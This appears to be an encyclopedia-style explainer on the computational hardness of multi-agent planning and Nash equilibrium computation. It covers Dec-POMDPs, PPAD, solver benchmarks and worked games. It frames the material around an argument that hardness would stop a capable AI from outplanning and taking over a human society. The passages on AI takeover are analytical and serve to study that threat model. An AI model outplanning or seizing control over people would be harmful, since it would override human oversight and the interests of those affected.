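# Computational hardness of multi-agent planning and whether it limits outmaneuvering many opponents

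## What is being asked, and what does "computationally hard" mean?

Multi-agent planning is the task of choosing actions when several decision-makers affect the outcome, whether they share a goal or oppose one another. Game theory defines what counts as a good choice in this setting, and computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to find one. Since the 1980s, researchers have used both to prove that many forms of strategic reasoning are intractable, meaning that no known method, and in some cases no possible method, solves every instance in a reasonable time. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) presents such results as barriers within economics and game theory.

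The same theorems bear on a common worry about artificial intelligence, that a very capable system could outplan a whole society by predicting what thousands of people will do and choosing its own moves accordingly. If planning against many agents is provably intractable, perhaps no system could do that, and a large enough group of people would be safe from being outplanned. Whether this follows depends on exactly what the theorems cover, and explaining that requires some definitions.

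### A small game

A raider can attack one of two depots each night, and a single guard can watch one of them. The northern depot holds goods worth 3, and the southern depot holds goods worth 1. If both go to the same depot, the raider gets nothing. The guard loses whatever the raider gets.

| Raider's payoff | Guard in the north | Guard in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Raider goes north | 0 | 3 |
| Raider goes south | 1 | 0 |

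A *strategy* is a complete rule for what a player does in every situation that the player can observe. Here nobody observes anything before choosing, so a strategy is either a single depot or a *mixed strategy*, which picks a depot at random with fixed probabilities. A *best response* is a strategy that earns a player the most, given the other players' strategies. If the guard always stands in the north, the raider's best response is to go south. The guard's best response is then to move south, the raider's is to go north, and the guard's is to return north, which starts the cycle again.

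The players can escape this circle by choosing at random. Suppose the raider goes north with probability *p*. The raider earns 1 − *p* on average if the guard is in the north and 3*p* if the guard is in the south. These are equal at *p* = 1/4, where the raider averages 3/4 whatever the guard does. No other value of *p* guarantees as much, so 3/4 is the raider's *maximin value*, the highest expected payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the others do. A similar calculation shows that the guard can hold the raider to 3/4 by guarding the north with probability 3/4. When both play this way, neither can gain by switching alone, so their strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of independently chosen strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest.

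Maximin play and equilibrium play agree here only because the players' interests are exactly opposed. Suppose instead that the guard's employer docks the guard 1 for any successful raid, whichever depot it hits. In the only equilibrium of this new game, the raider goes north half the time, because only then does the guard have no reason to prefer either post. The raider still averages 3/4, but that average is no longer guaranteed. If the guard abandoned the equilibrium and stayed in the north every night, the raider's average would fall to 1/2. A raider who still went north one time in four, as in the original game, would average 3/4 whatever the guard did, and could work out those odds without knowing the guard's pay.

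The game also has *imperfect information*, which means some player does not see everything that has happened. Here, the raider sets out without seeing where the guard stands. If the raider could look first, the guard would do best to stay in the north, and the raider would collect 1 from the south each night, which is 1/4 more than without looking.

Anyone can solve this by hand. But *n* guards, each choosing between two posts, have 2ⁿ possible arrangements, or 1,024 for ten guards and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

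### How the work grows

Complexity theorists measure an algorithm's work against *input size*, *n*, which is roughly the number of symbols it takes to write the problem down. They call an algorithm efficient if its number of steps stays below some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*², and inefficient if the number grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. At *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000 steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second some 40,000 years. A machine a thousand times faster would raise the reachable size only from 100 to 110 when the work grows as 2ⁿ, compared with a roughly 32-fold increase when it grows as *n*².

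For games, whether an algorithm is efficient depends on what *n* stands for. A full payoff table for 30 players with two actions each holds about 32 billion numbers. An algorithm can run in time polynomial in the size of that table and still take time exponential in the number of players.

Theorists compare problems by means of *reductions*. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient recipe for rewriting any instance of A as an instance of B with the same answer. A Sudoku, for example, turns into a list of logical conditions on 729 true-or-false variables, one for each pairing of a cell with a digit. Anyone with a fast method for satisfying such lists therefore has a fast method for Sudoku. Read the other way, the recipe passes hardness along: if A is hard, B must be hard as well. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class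 reduces to it, so that nothing in the class is harder. (Sudoku here means puzzles on ever larger grids. The newspaper grid has a fixed size, and theorems about growth do not apply to it.)

Five classes matter for what follows.

**P** contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Putting a list of names into alphabetical order is one.

**NP** contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however long it takes to find them. For example, anyone can see whether a finished jigsaw puzzle fits together. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) lists jigsaws and Sudoku among the NP-complete problems. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists work on the assumption that they do.

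**PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding who wins at Reversi from a given position, on a board of any size. To confirm that a move wins, a program must consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on until the board is full. It can go through these lines of play one at a time and erase each before starting the next, so it needs little memory but a lot of time.

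**PPAD** contains search problems in which a path-following argument guarantees that a solution exists. The argument resembles a walk through a huge building with one-way doors, where each room has at most one door in and one door out. A visitor who starts in a room with no door in can never return to an earlier room, because the visitor has already used the only entrance to every other room on the path. The walk must therefore end in a room with no door out. But a short rule can describe a building with exponentially many rooms, and nobody knows a fast general way to find where the walk ends. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. NP-completeness fits this problem poorly because the natural yes-or-no question, whether the game has an equilibrium, always has the answer yes.

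**NEXP** contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time. One example is covering a square floor with patterned tiles whose edges must match. If the width is given as a 30-digit number, the problem's description is short, but the floor may need close to 10⁶⁰ tiles, so writing out a layout takes time exponential in the length of that description. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) used this tiling puzzle to prove that planning for a team whose members see different things is NEXP-complete.

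Every problem in P is also in NP, every problem in NP is in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is in NEXP. PPAD lies between P and the search version of NP. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so a NEXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. Researchers assume the same about complete problems for PPAD, NP and PSPACE, but have not proved it.

### What a hardness theorem covers

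Most hardness theorems concern the worst case, meaning that no fast algorithm handles *every* instance. They leave open how hard typical instances are. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives the example of graph isomorphism, which is deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their nodes. No known polynomial-time algorithm settles every pair of networks, but a quick test settles almost all of them. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) lists excessive pessimism among the main weaknesses of worst-case analysis, which has no way to describe the special features of a given field's data. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem*, on Computational Complexity (2026), goes further and says that AI and other advances now deliver most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while codes remain unbroken.

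Still, a hard problem has more than a few hard instances. If an algorithm failed on only finitely many inputs, its programmers could fix it by storing those answers in a table. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) gathers stronger theorems that limit how well any heuristic can do on such problems. In a contest, someone may also search for the hard cases. For example, the sorting method quicksort is fast on most lists, but the online essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that an attacker who chooses the list can force it into its worst case, where the work grows as *n*².

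A theorem may also cover only exact answers. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites an exact solution for 85,900 cities and a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. The corresponding approximation in games is an *ε-approximate equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by switching alone, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the first version of the depot game, suppose the raider goes north half the time and the guard stays north three nights in four. The guard could then save 1/4 a night by always staying north. Dividing by 3, the range of the payoffs, gives 1/12, so this pair of strategies is a 1/12-approximate equilibrium. Only some hardness theorems extend to approximate answers, so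 one has to check each theorem.

How fast an algorithm's running time grows with input size *n* is different from how long it takes on a given input. Aaronson concedes that an exponential algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would beat a polynomial one taking *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ in practice. At *n* = 1,000, the first needs barely more than one step and the second needs 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰. Such cases are unusual, and he observes that "polynomial" has matched "fast in practice" often enough for theorists to be comfortable equating the two. But two programs with the same growth curve can differ a thousandfold in speed because of better code or specialised chips, and complexity classes don't reflect that difference.

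In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a proof that an algorithm can solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve at most three true-or-false variables. Either proof, if correct, would overturn an assumption behind hundreds of results in computer science. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), independent scientists had not yet confirmed either proof, and Anthropic wrote that its result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice.

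Finally, a hardness theorem describes how difficult it is to find the perfect answer, whereas the result of a contest depends on the difference between two solvers. Neither Magnus Carlsen nor any chess engine plays perfect chess. *Complexity no Bar to AI* calculates that Komodo, a leading engine in 2016 with a rating of 3358, would average 0.94 points a game against Carlsen at his peak rating of about 2882, and would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. No theorem about the difficulty of perfect chess could have provided those figures. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, two careful players always draw, so extra computing power helps neither of them.

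### The argument to be tested

Critics of the idea of a sudden AI takeover, the writer Ramez Naam among them, have appealed to computational hardness, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out a general argument of this kind in numbered steps in order to reject it. The version at issue here concerns a *coalition*, that is, several players with a common goal, who may or may not share information and random choices. It has four premises, the later ones leaning on the earlier:

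1. To outplan a large group of people, a planner must solve problems of the kinds that complexity theorists have shown to be hard, such as computing an equilibrium among many players or finding the best plan when much is out of sight.
2. No planner, however capable, can solve those problems at the sizes that real conflicts involve, because the work grows too fast.
3. So a better planner gains little over a worse one. A thousand times the computing power buys a slightly larger problem, as in the step from 100 to 110.
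4. So a large coalition of people is safe from being outplanned, and becomes safer as it grows, since every new member makes the planner's problem bigger.

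## How hard is it for teammates who see different things to plan together?

One of the firmest hardness results supporting the first premise of that argument concerns a team whose members share a goal but cannot tell each other what they observe while they act. No polynomial-time algorithm can plan for every such team, whether or not P equals NP. Because the setting has no opponent, the theorem describes how hard it is for a team to coordinate, but does not show which side in a conflict would have that difficulty.

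### The model

*Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) describes DecTiger, a standard test problem in which two agents stand in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. At each step, each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. Listening gives an agent a noisy hint about where the tiger is, which the other agent does not hear. Opening the treasure door earns the team a reward, which is larger if both agents open it together, and opening the tiger's door brings a large penalty. Once either agent opens a door, the game resets, and play continues until a fixed number of steps has passed. An agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice would like to open the right door, but it doesn't know what its partner has heard.

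The general form of such a problem is a *Dec-POMDP*, short for decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to *m*;
- a finite set *S* of states of the world, with a known starting state or known odds for it;
- for each agent *i*, a finite set *Aᵢ* of actions and a finite set *Oᵢ* of observations;
- transition probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that the world moves from state *s* to state *s*′ when the agents take the actions *a* = (*a*₁, …, *aₘ*);
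- observation probabilities Pr(*o* | *a*, *s*′), the chance that the agents then observe *o* = (*o*₁, …, *oₘ*), each seeing only its own part;
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), a single number that the whole team shares;
- a horizon *T*, the number of steps.

A strategy for one agent, called a "policy" in this literature, assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might have made so far. A joint strategy is one strategy per agent, and the aim is to find the joint strategy with the highest expected total reward over *T* steps. Theorists turn this into a yes-or-no question by asking whether any joint strategy has an expected total reward of at least *K*.

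The agents act separately, but they can plan together. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, assume that teammates share everything they know before they set out. The teammates can spend as long as they like working through every contingency on one computer. Planning is still hard because they must prepare for when each of them will have only its own observations to go on.

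### From one agent to two

Planning for a single agent that sees the whole state at every step is P-complete, so an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. The algorithm starts at the last step, finds the best action in each state, and works backward one step at a time, using the values it has already found.

With a single agent that sees only part of the state, the problem is a POMDP, and planning is PSPACE-complete. (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved both results in 1987.) Such an agent can still compress everything it has seen into a *belief*, which is a probability for each state. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, it updates its belief *b* to a new belief *b*′ by Bayes' rule:

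*b*′(*s*′) ∝ Pr(*o* | *a*, *s*′) · Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *b*(*s*)

A single agent in the tiger problem, if all its hints are equally reliable, needs to remember only how many more times it has heard the tiger on the left than on the right. Because the agent's best action depends only on its belief and the time left, a program can work out the best action after one history without looking at the others, then erase its work and go on to the next. The program therefore needs only a modest amount of memory, however long the search takes.

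Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that planning is NEXP-complete for two or more agents that see different things. They add that any algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case, growing like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. All three results assume a horizon shorter than the number of states. With no limit on the horizon, no algorithm can solve the planning problem in general, even for one agent.

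The jump in difficulty occurs because a belief about the state of the world no longer summarizes everything an agent needs to know to choose an action. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2009) explain in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that each agent is also uncertain about the others' observations and beliefs. Suppose agent 1 has heard the tiger on the left twice. Whether it should open the right door depends on whether agent 2 is about to do the same, which depends on what agent 2 has heard and what its strategy prescribes after hearing it. But the planner has to choose that prescription to suit everything agent 1 might do, including after hints agent 1 didn't hear, so it can't settle each prescription separately.

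Planning remains this hard even when nothing is hidden from the team as a whole. In a *Dec-MDP*, the agents' combined observations always reveal the exact state, although no single agent sees all of it. The 2000 paper proved that this case is also NEXP-complete for three or more agents and left the two-agent case open. The 2002 journal version proved that the two-agent case is NEXP-complete as well.

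### How the tiling proof works

The proof rewrites the tiling puzzle from the previous section as a planning problem for two agents. The puzzle specifies the types of tile, which types may lie side by side, which may lie one above the other, and which tile goes in the upper left corner. The question is whether tiles can cover an *N* × *N* floor under these rules.

In the planning problem that Bernstein and colleagues build from it, chance picks two squares of the floor. Agent 1 sees the position of the first square and agent 2 the position of the second. Each then names a tile, without knowing which square the other has seen. The team receives 0 if the answers pass four checks and −1 if they fail any of them:

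1. If the two squares are the same, the tiles must be the same.
2. If the first square is the upper left corner, its tile must be the prescribed one.
3. If the first square lies directly to the left of the second, the two tiles must be allowed side by side.
4. If the first square lies directly above the second, the two tiles must be allowed one above the other.

If a valid tiling exists, both agents can memorise it and answer from it, which gives them an expected reward of 0. Conversely, if some joint strategy has an expected reward of exactly 0, the agents must pass the checks on every pair of squares, because every pair has some chance of coming up. The first check ensures that both agents use the same map from squares to tiles, and the other three ensure that this map is a valid tiling. A program that could determine whether the team can reach 0 could therefore determine whether the floor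 can be tiled.

The rewritten problem also has to be short, or the rewriting would not count as a reduction. When the width is a 30-digit number, the planning problem cannot have a state for each square. Instead, the agents receive the coordinates one binary digit at a time, over about 400 steps. The state records only the latest digit, how many digits have come so far, and what they have shown about how the two squares are related. Checking whether two long numbers are equal or differ by one takes very little memory if their digits arrive in pairs.

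An agent that saw both squares could easily look up two tiles that suit that pair, and it could often avoid every penalty even on a floor that nobody can tile. Only the separation forces the team to have a consistent answer for the entire floor. Detectives rely on the same effect when they question two suspects in separate rooms. Bernstein and colleagues connect their result to a 1991 theorem by Babai, Fortnow and Lund about questioning two provers who cannot confer.

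The proof shows that perfect joint planning is hard, but it leaves open whether a planner could easily get close to perfect. A floor 4 squares wide has 256 ordered pairs of squares, so a joint strategy with a single bad join loses only 1/256 on average. On the 30-digit floor, the loss could be as small as 10⁻¹²⁰.

### Counting the strategies

An agent's strategy must specify an action for every sequence of observations it might have had. With |O| possible observations at each step, a plan of T steps has 1 + |O| + … + |O|^(T−1) such sequences, or (|O|^T − 1)/(|O| − 1). An agent with |A| actions therefore has |A|^((|O|^T − 1)/(|O| − 1)) strategies. In DecTiger, which has three actions and two possible hints, each agent has 27 strategies for two steps and 14,348,907 for four.

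| Steps | Observation sequences per agent | Strategies per agent | Joint strategies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | about 4.8 million |
| 4 | 15 | about 14 million | about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | about 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | about 3.8 × 10²⁹ |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10⁴⁸⁸ | about 10⁹⁷⁶ |

These counts leave out mixed strategies, but this doesn't lower the best expected reward the team can get. A mixed strategy's expected reward is an average over the fixed joint strategies it mixes, so it can't exceed that of the best one, even if all the agents see the same coin tosses. Randomness can help when agents cannot remember their whole history, and Bernstein, Amato and colleagues give such agents a shared source of randomness so that they can coordinate without sending messages.

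The number of joint strategies grows faster with added planning steps than with added agents. For two agents planning over five steps, adding a third agent would multiply the number by about 6 × 10¹⁴, while adding a sixth step would multiply it by about 3 × 10³⁰.

But a huge number of strategies does not by itself make a problem hard. Suppose a single agent heard both hints and controlled both bodies. It would have nine actions and four possible observations per step, which gives about 10²⁰ strategies over three steps, some 20 trillion times as many as the separated pair has. Yet it could choose among them more efficiently than the pair can, by planning backwards from the last step. Across its three decisions, it could face 1,333 possible histories of actions and observations. It would compare nine actions for each history, so it would need only about 12,000 evaluations.

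### What makes the problem easier

Free and reliable communication removes the jump, because it turns the team into that single agent. Goldman and Zilberstein note that if free messages also reveal the full state, planning drops to P-complete. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, measured the difference on DecTiger at ten steps. Without communication, the best joint strategy earns 15.2 and took 271 seconds to find. With full communication, the best strategy earns 60.5 and took under a second to find.

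Communication that carries a penalty or sometimes fails does not make planning easier in the worst case. Goldman and Zilberstein point out that the penalty may be too high for messages to be worth sending, which leaves the planner with the original problem. Al-Husseini and colleagues prove that planning stays NEXP-complete when agents can share information only part of the time. In practice, partial communication can still improve results a lot. In their example of a medical evacuation by aircraft and boats over seven steps, a team that could talk some of the time scored 6.36, compared with 6.62 with full communication and 3.27 with none. In a firefighting problem, however, even full communication hardly improved the result.

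Agents without a radio can still signal through their actions if their teammates can see the effects. Two robots might agree in advance to meet at one place if the first sees the second at a certain spot, and at another place otherwise. The Dec-POMDP model already includes such signals, so the planner must also decide what the agents should tell each other through their actions.

Planning is also easier when the agents have little effect on one another. Goldman and Zilberstein consider rovers that move around a planet and want to meet. If neither rover's movements or observations affect the other's, and their positions together make up the whole state, the problem becomes NP-complete. Each rover can then choose its actions using only its current location and the time. With ten locations and ten steps, a general strategy would list an action for each of 1,111,111,111 sequences of observations,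 while the rover's strategy fits in a table of 100 entries. A planner can write that table down and check it quickly, although finding the best one may still be hard. If there is also a single meeting place and every action carries the same penalty, the problem becomes P-complete, because each rover should take the shortest route there. Goldman and Zilberstein show that a common goal without this independence leaves the problem NEXP-complete. Independence is easily lost, for example when two rovers push the same obstacle from opposite sides.

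Settling for a good plan instead of the best one does not make the problem easier in general, even though the tiling proof depends on tiny losses. Goldman and Zilberstein report that Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein proved in 2003 that approximating the optimum is still NEXP-hard. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) also lists planning to within a margin ε of the best as NEXP-hard. Like the original theorem, this result is about the worst case, so it does not establish how well a program does on a given team.

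### What solvers reach in practice

The leading exact solver is RS-MAA∗, which Koops and colleagues published in 2023 and Al-Husseini and colleagues still called the state of the art in March 2026. It builds a joint strategy one entry at a time, where each entry is one agent's action after one sequence of observations. For each unfinished strategy, it assumes that the agents will share their observations once, which gives an optimistic estimate of what the team could still earn. It always extends the candidate with the highest estimate, and when that candidate is complete, no other strategy can do better. The program also merges histories that call for the same behaviour. For instance, in DecTiger the order in which an agent heard its hints often makes no difference.

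With these techniques, RS-MAA∗ solved DecTiger exactly for 12 steps, up from the previous record of 6. The number of joint strategies at 12 steps has more than 3,900 digits. On a problem about recycling robots, it raised the number of steps solved from 80 to 1,500. The exponential growth remains, though. In tests by Al-Husseini and colleagues, DecTiger took 1 second at eight steps, 6 seconds at nine and 271 seconds at ten. BoxPushing, in which two robots move boxes together, took 18 seconds at four steps and ran out of memory at five.

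Approximate solvers go much further. A 2024 solver by Koops and colleagues limits agents' memory to their last few observations (at most three in their tests) and discards unpromising candidates early. A companion program calculates an upper bound, a total that no joint strategy can exceed, by assuming that the agents learn the true state every few steps. The table shows the best result from their comparison of the solver with two older programs, next to the lowest known upper bound.

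| Problem | Steps | Random actions | Best joint strategy found | Upper bound | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxPushing | 100 | −120.5 | 2,433.5 | 2,453.4 | 0.8% |
| Mars | 100 | −122.7 | 249.9 | 265.7 | 6% |
| Grid | 50 | 12.2 | 40.5 | 47.2 | 14% |
| DecTiger | 100 | −4,622.2 | 170.9 | 206.4 | 17% |

The true shortfall may be smaller, since nobody knows whether a team can reach the upper bound. This uncertainty hardly matters for BoxPushing, because the program's 100-step solution is provably within 1% of the best. The program found it in minutes, while an exact solver runs out of memory on the same problem at five steps. The hardness of approximation doesn't rule this out, because the guarantee covers only this one problem and was known only after the program ran. The programs did less well on Grid, where the best long strategies require moves that look bad in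 the short run. A solver that judges a move by the next few steps tends to miss such moves.

All of this concerns very small teams. DecTiger has two agents and two states, and the solver starts with a complete table of the probabilities. For 30 agents with three actions each, that table would have to cover about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations of actions in every state, so a planner would need a shorter description of the problem before it could start.

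## How hard is it to compute a Nash equilibrium?

Teammates can look for the joint strategy that best serves their shared goal. Players with different goals have no shared standard for what is best, so game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium instead. An AI might try to compute one to predict how thousands of self-interested people would respond to one another. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof gives no fast way to find it. Between 2005 and 2009, computer scientists gathered strong evidence that no fast method works for every game, or even for every two-player game.

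### Why the problem needed its own class

Computing a Nash equilibrium is almost certainly not NP-complete, unlike most problems that people call intractable. Suppose someone could rewrite any list of logical conditions as a game, so that any equilibrium of the game revealed whether the conditions could all hold at once. If they couldn't, the game would still have an equilibrium, and that equilibrium would be a short, easily checked proof that the list has no solution. Nobody knows how to give such proofs in general. For example, a finished grid proves that a giant Sudoku has a solution, but there is no known way to give a similarly short proof that a Sudoku has none. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, note that any such rewriting would imply NP = coNP, meaning that these short proofs always exist, which theorists consider very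 unlikely.

The class that does fit is PPAD, and its basic problem, End-of-the-Line, makes the walk through one-way doors precise. The rooms are all the strings of *n* binary digits. Two short programs name a successor and a predecessor for each string, and an arrow runs from *v* to *w* only if the programs agree, so that *w* is the successor of *v* and *v* is the predecessor of *w*. Each string therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. The string of all zeros has an arrow out but none in. The task is to find any other string with exactly one arrow. With three digits, the arrows might look like this:

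| String | Arrow from | Arrow to |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | 101 |
| 101 | 000 | 011 |
| 011 | 101 | 110 |
| 110 | 011 | none |
| 010 | none | 111 |
| 111 | 010 | none |
| 001 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 001 | 001 |

A walk from 000 passes through 101 and 011 and stops at 110, which is an answer. The strings 010 and 111 are also answers, although the walk never reaches them. The strings 001 and 100 point at each other, so neither is an answer. With 100 digits, the table would have about 10³⁰ rows, so a solver would have to find a shortcut by studying the two programs. PPAD consists of the search problems that reduce to this one.

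### From games to paths and back

The depot game shows how an equilibrium can be the end of a path. If the raider goes north with probability *p* and the guard stays north with probability *q*, each pair of mixed strategies is a point in a square. An arrow at each point can show how dissatisfied players would shift their probabilities. At *p* = 1/2 and *q* = 3/4, the arrow points towards higher *q*, because the guard would do better by staying north more often and the raider has no preference. Only the equilibrium, at *p* = 1/4 and *q* = 3/4, has no arrow. Nash's proof relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map of the square to itself leaves at least one point in place.

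We can find such a point by cutting the square into tiny triangles and colouring each corner red, yellow or blue according to the direction of its arrow. In a triangle with all three colours, the arrows point in conflicting directions. Since arrows change little over such a short distance, these must all be close to zero, so the players are close to an equilibrium. To find a three-coloured triangle, we treat each side with one red and one yellow end as a door that a walker can pass through only with red on the left. A triangle with red and yellow corners but no blue one has exactly two doors, one in and one out, while a three-coloured triangle has only one. The colours along the edge of the square provide a way in but no way out, so the walk must end in a three-coloured triangle. This is End-of-the-Line with triangles as rooms, so finding an approximate equilibrium belongs to PPAD.

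Showing that the problem is PPAD-complete requires the opposite conversion, from an arbitrary set of paths to a game. Daskalakis and colleagues first draw the paths inside a cube and define a continuous function that moves every point noticeably, except near the loose ends of a path. They then build a game whose players calculate this function. Each player can stop or go, and the probability of going represents a number between 0 and 1.

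For example, a game with four players *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* can multiply two probabilities. Each player either stops or goes, and *x*, *y* and *z* go with probabilities *X*, *Y* and *Z*. Player *w* earns 1 for stopping if *x* and *y* both go, and 1 for going if *z* goes. Player *z* earns 1 for doing the opposite of *w*. If *Z* were larger than *X*·*Y*, *w* would go, so *z* would stop and *Z* would be 0, which is not larger. If *Z* were smaller than *X*·*Y*, *w* would stop, so *z* would go and *Z* would be 1, which is not smaller. So in any equilibrium *Z* = *X*·*Y*. If *x* and *y* each go half the time, *z* goes a quarter of the time.

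Other small groups of players add or compare numbers. Three players represent a point in the cube, the rest calculate where the function sends it, and payoffs make the first three copy the result. In equilibrium, the function must send the point to itself, so the point marks a loose end.

The players that compare two numbers may output anything when the numbers are equal. No redesign can fix this, because a comparison that also worked for equal numbers would make it possible to build a game with no equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues work around this by computing the function at many nearby points and averaging the results.

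The resulting game has many players, but each interacts with only a few others. The last step sorts them into three groups, so that no two players in a group affect each other, and assigns each group a "lawyer". Each lawyer chooses one client from the group and an action for that client. To keep them from favouring their most profitable clients, the lawyers also play a high-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors, which forces them to choose each client equally often. The final game has only the three lawyers as players, whereas an earlier version of the proof needed four players.

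Many researchers expected two-player games to be easier, partly because a two-player game whose payoffs are fractions always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions, while a three-player game may not. But Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that the two-player problem is also PPAD-complete. In a two-player game, the expected payoff of an action is a weighted sum of the opponent's probabilities, so it cannot reproduce a product of two variables, such as *X*·*Y*. However, the function in the cube can be computed without such products, by adding, comparing and multiplying by constants, and a two-player game can carry out all three operations. The problem stays PPAD-complete even if every payoff is 0 or 1.

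Aaronson calls computing an equilibrium "as close to NP-complete as it could possibly be", given that a solution always exists. The evidence that it is hard is still somewhat weaker than for NP-complete problems, because PPAD could turn out to be easy even if P and NP differ. The theorem also doesn't show that people are at an equilibrium that a planner fails to find. Daskalakis and colleagues repeat a remark about economic prediction: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." If nobody can find a game's equilibria, a planner that somehow computed one would have no particular reason to expect its opponents to be playing it.

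### Where linear programming works

A linear program looks for the largest value of a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums, and since 1979 mathematicians have known how to solve linear programs in polynomial time. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, is a problem of this kind. In the original depot game, the raider chooses *p* and a guaranteed payoff *v* to

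maximise *v*, subject to *v* ≤ 1 − *p*, *v* ≤ 3*p* and 0 ≤ *p* ≤ 1.

The first two limits correspond to the guard's two posts, and the solution is *p* = 1/4 and *v* = 3/4, as before. If the guard had a thousand posts, there would be a thousand such limits, which a computer handles easily. The raider never has to work out what the guard wants, because the guard is aiming for the raider's worst case.

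When two players' interests aren't directly opposed, each player's probabilities have to make the *other* player willing to randomize. Chen and colleagues point out that finding an equilibrium would still be a linear program if we knew which actions each player uses with nonzero probability. But if each player has 50 actions, there are about 10³⁰ pairs of action sets to try.

A third player also removes the computational advantage of zero-sum games. Von Neumann and Morgenstern observed in the 1940s that adding a bystander who makes no choices, and whose payoff brings the total to zero, turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. Three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard as general two-player games, so a planner facing two opponents who choose independently cannot rely on linear programming to find an equilibrium.

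A *correlated equilibrium* is easier to compute. Suppose two trucks meet at a one-lane bridge. A truck that crosses alone earns 1, a truck that waits earns 0, and if both go, each loses 9. If the drivers choose independently and use the same strategy, the only equilibrium is for each to go with probability 1/10. Each truck then earns 0 on average, and the two crash in one of every hundred meetings on average. A traffic light that gives green to one truck at random and red to the other raises each truck's average to 1/2. Neither driver gains by disobeying it, because a driver who sees red knows that the other has green and would lose 9 by going, while a driver who sees green would give up 1 by waiting.

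In general, a mediator draws a joint action from a probability distribution *z* and privately tells each player its own part. If *a* is the recommended action, *b* the actions of the others and *u* the player's payoff, the player has no reason to switch to *a*′ if

Σ_b *z*(*a*, *b*) · [*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a*′, *b*)] ≥ 0.

Each such condition is a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities *z*, so the whole problem is a linear program. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to choose independently, so *z* must be a product of separate probabilities. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games*, identify this non-linear requirement as exactly what makes Nash equilibria hard to compute.

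A correlated equilibrium is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium, but it assumes that the players have a mediator or some common signal. The linear program for finding one needs an unknown for every joint action, so it grows as fast as the full payoff table. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found a way to avoid this growth for many games with compact descriptions, as long as each player has a manageable number of actions.

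### Exact and preferred equilibria

With three or more players, it may be impossible to write an exact equilibrium as a list of fractions. Nash gave a three-player game with whole-number payoffs whose equilibria all involve irrational probabilities. Becker, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games*, cite a four-player game whose only equilibrium cannot be expressed even with square roots, cube roots and the like. For this reason, PPAD-completeness for three or more players concerns approximate equilibria. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain much by switching strategies, but the probabilities may be quite different from those in any exact equilibrium.

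A planner may also care which equilibrium it finds. The bridge game has three: the mixed one, and two in which one truck always goes and the other always waits. According to *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023), deciding whether a game has an equilibrium in which a player sometimes uses a particular action is NP-hard, even with two players. So is finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Such problems can be NP-hard because they involve questions whose answer can be no. A planner that wanted to rule out an opponent's move on equilibrium grounds would have to solve the first problem, because finding one equilibrium that doesn't use the move leaves open whether another does.

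### How close can an algorithm get?

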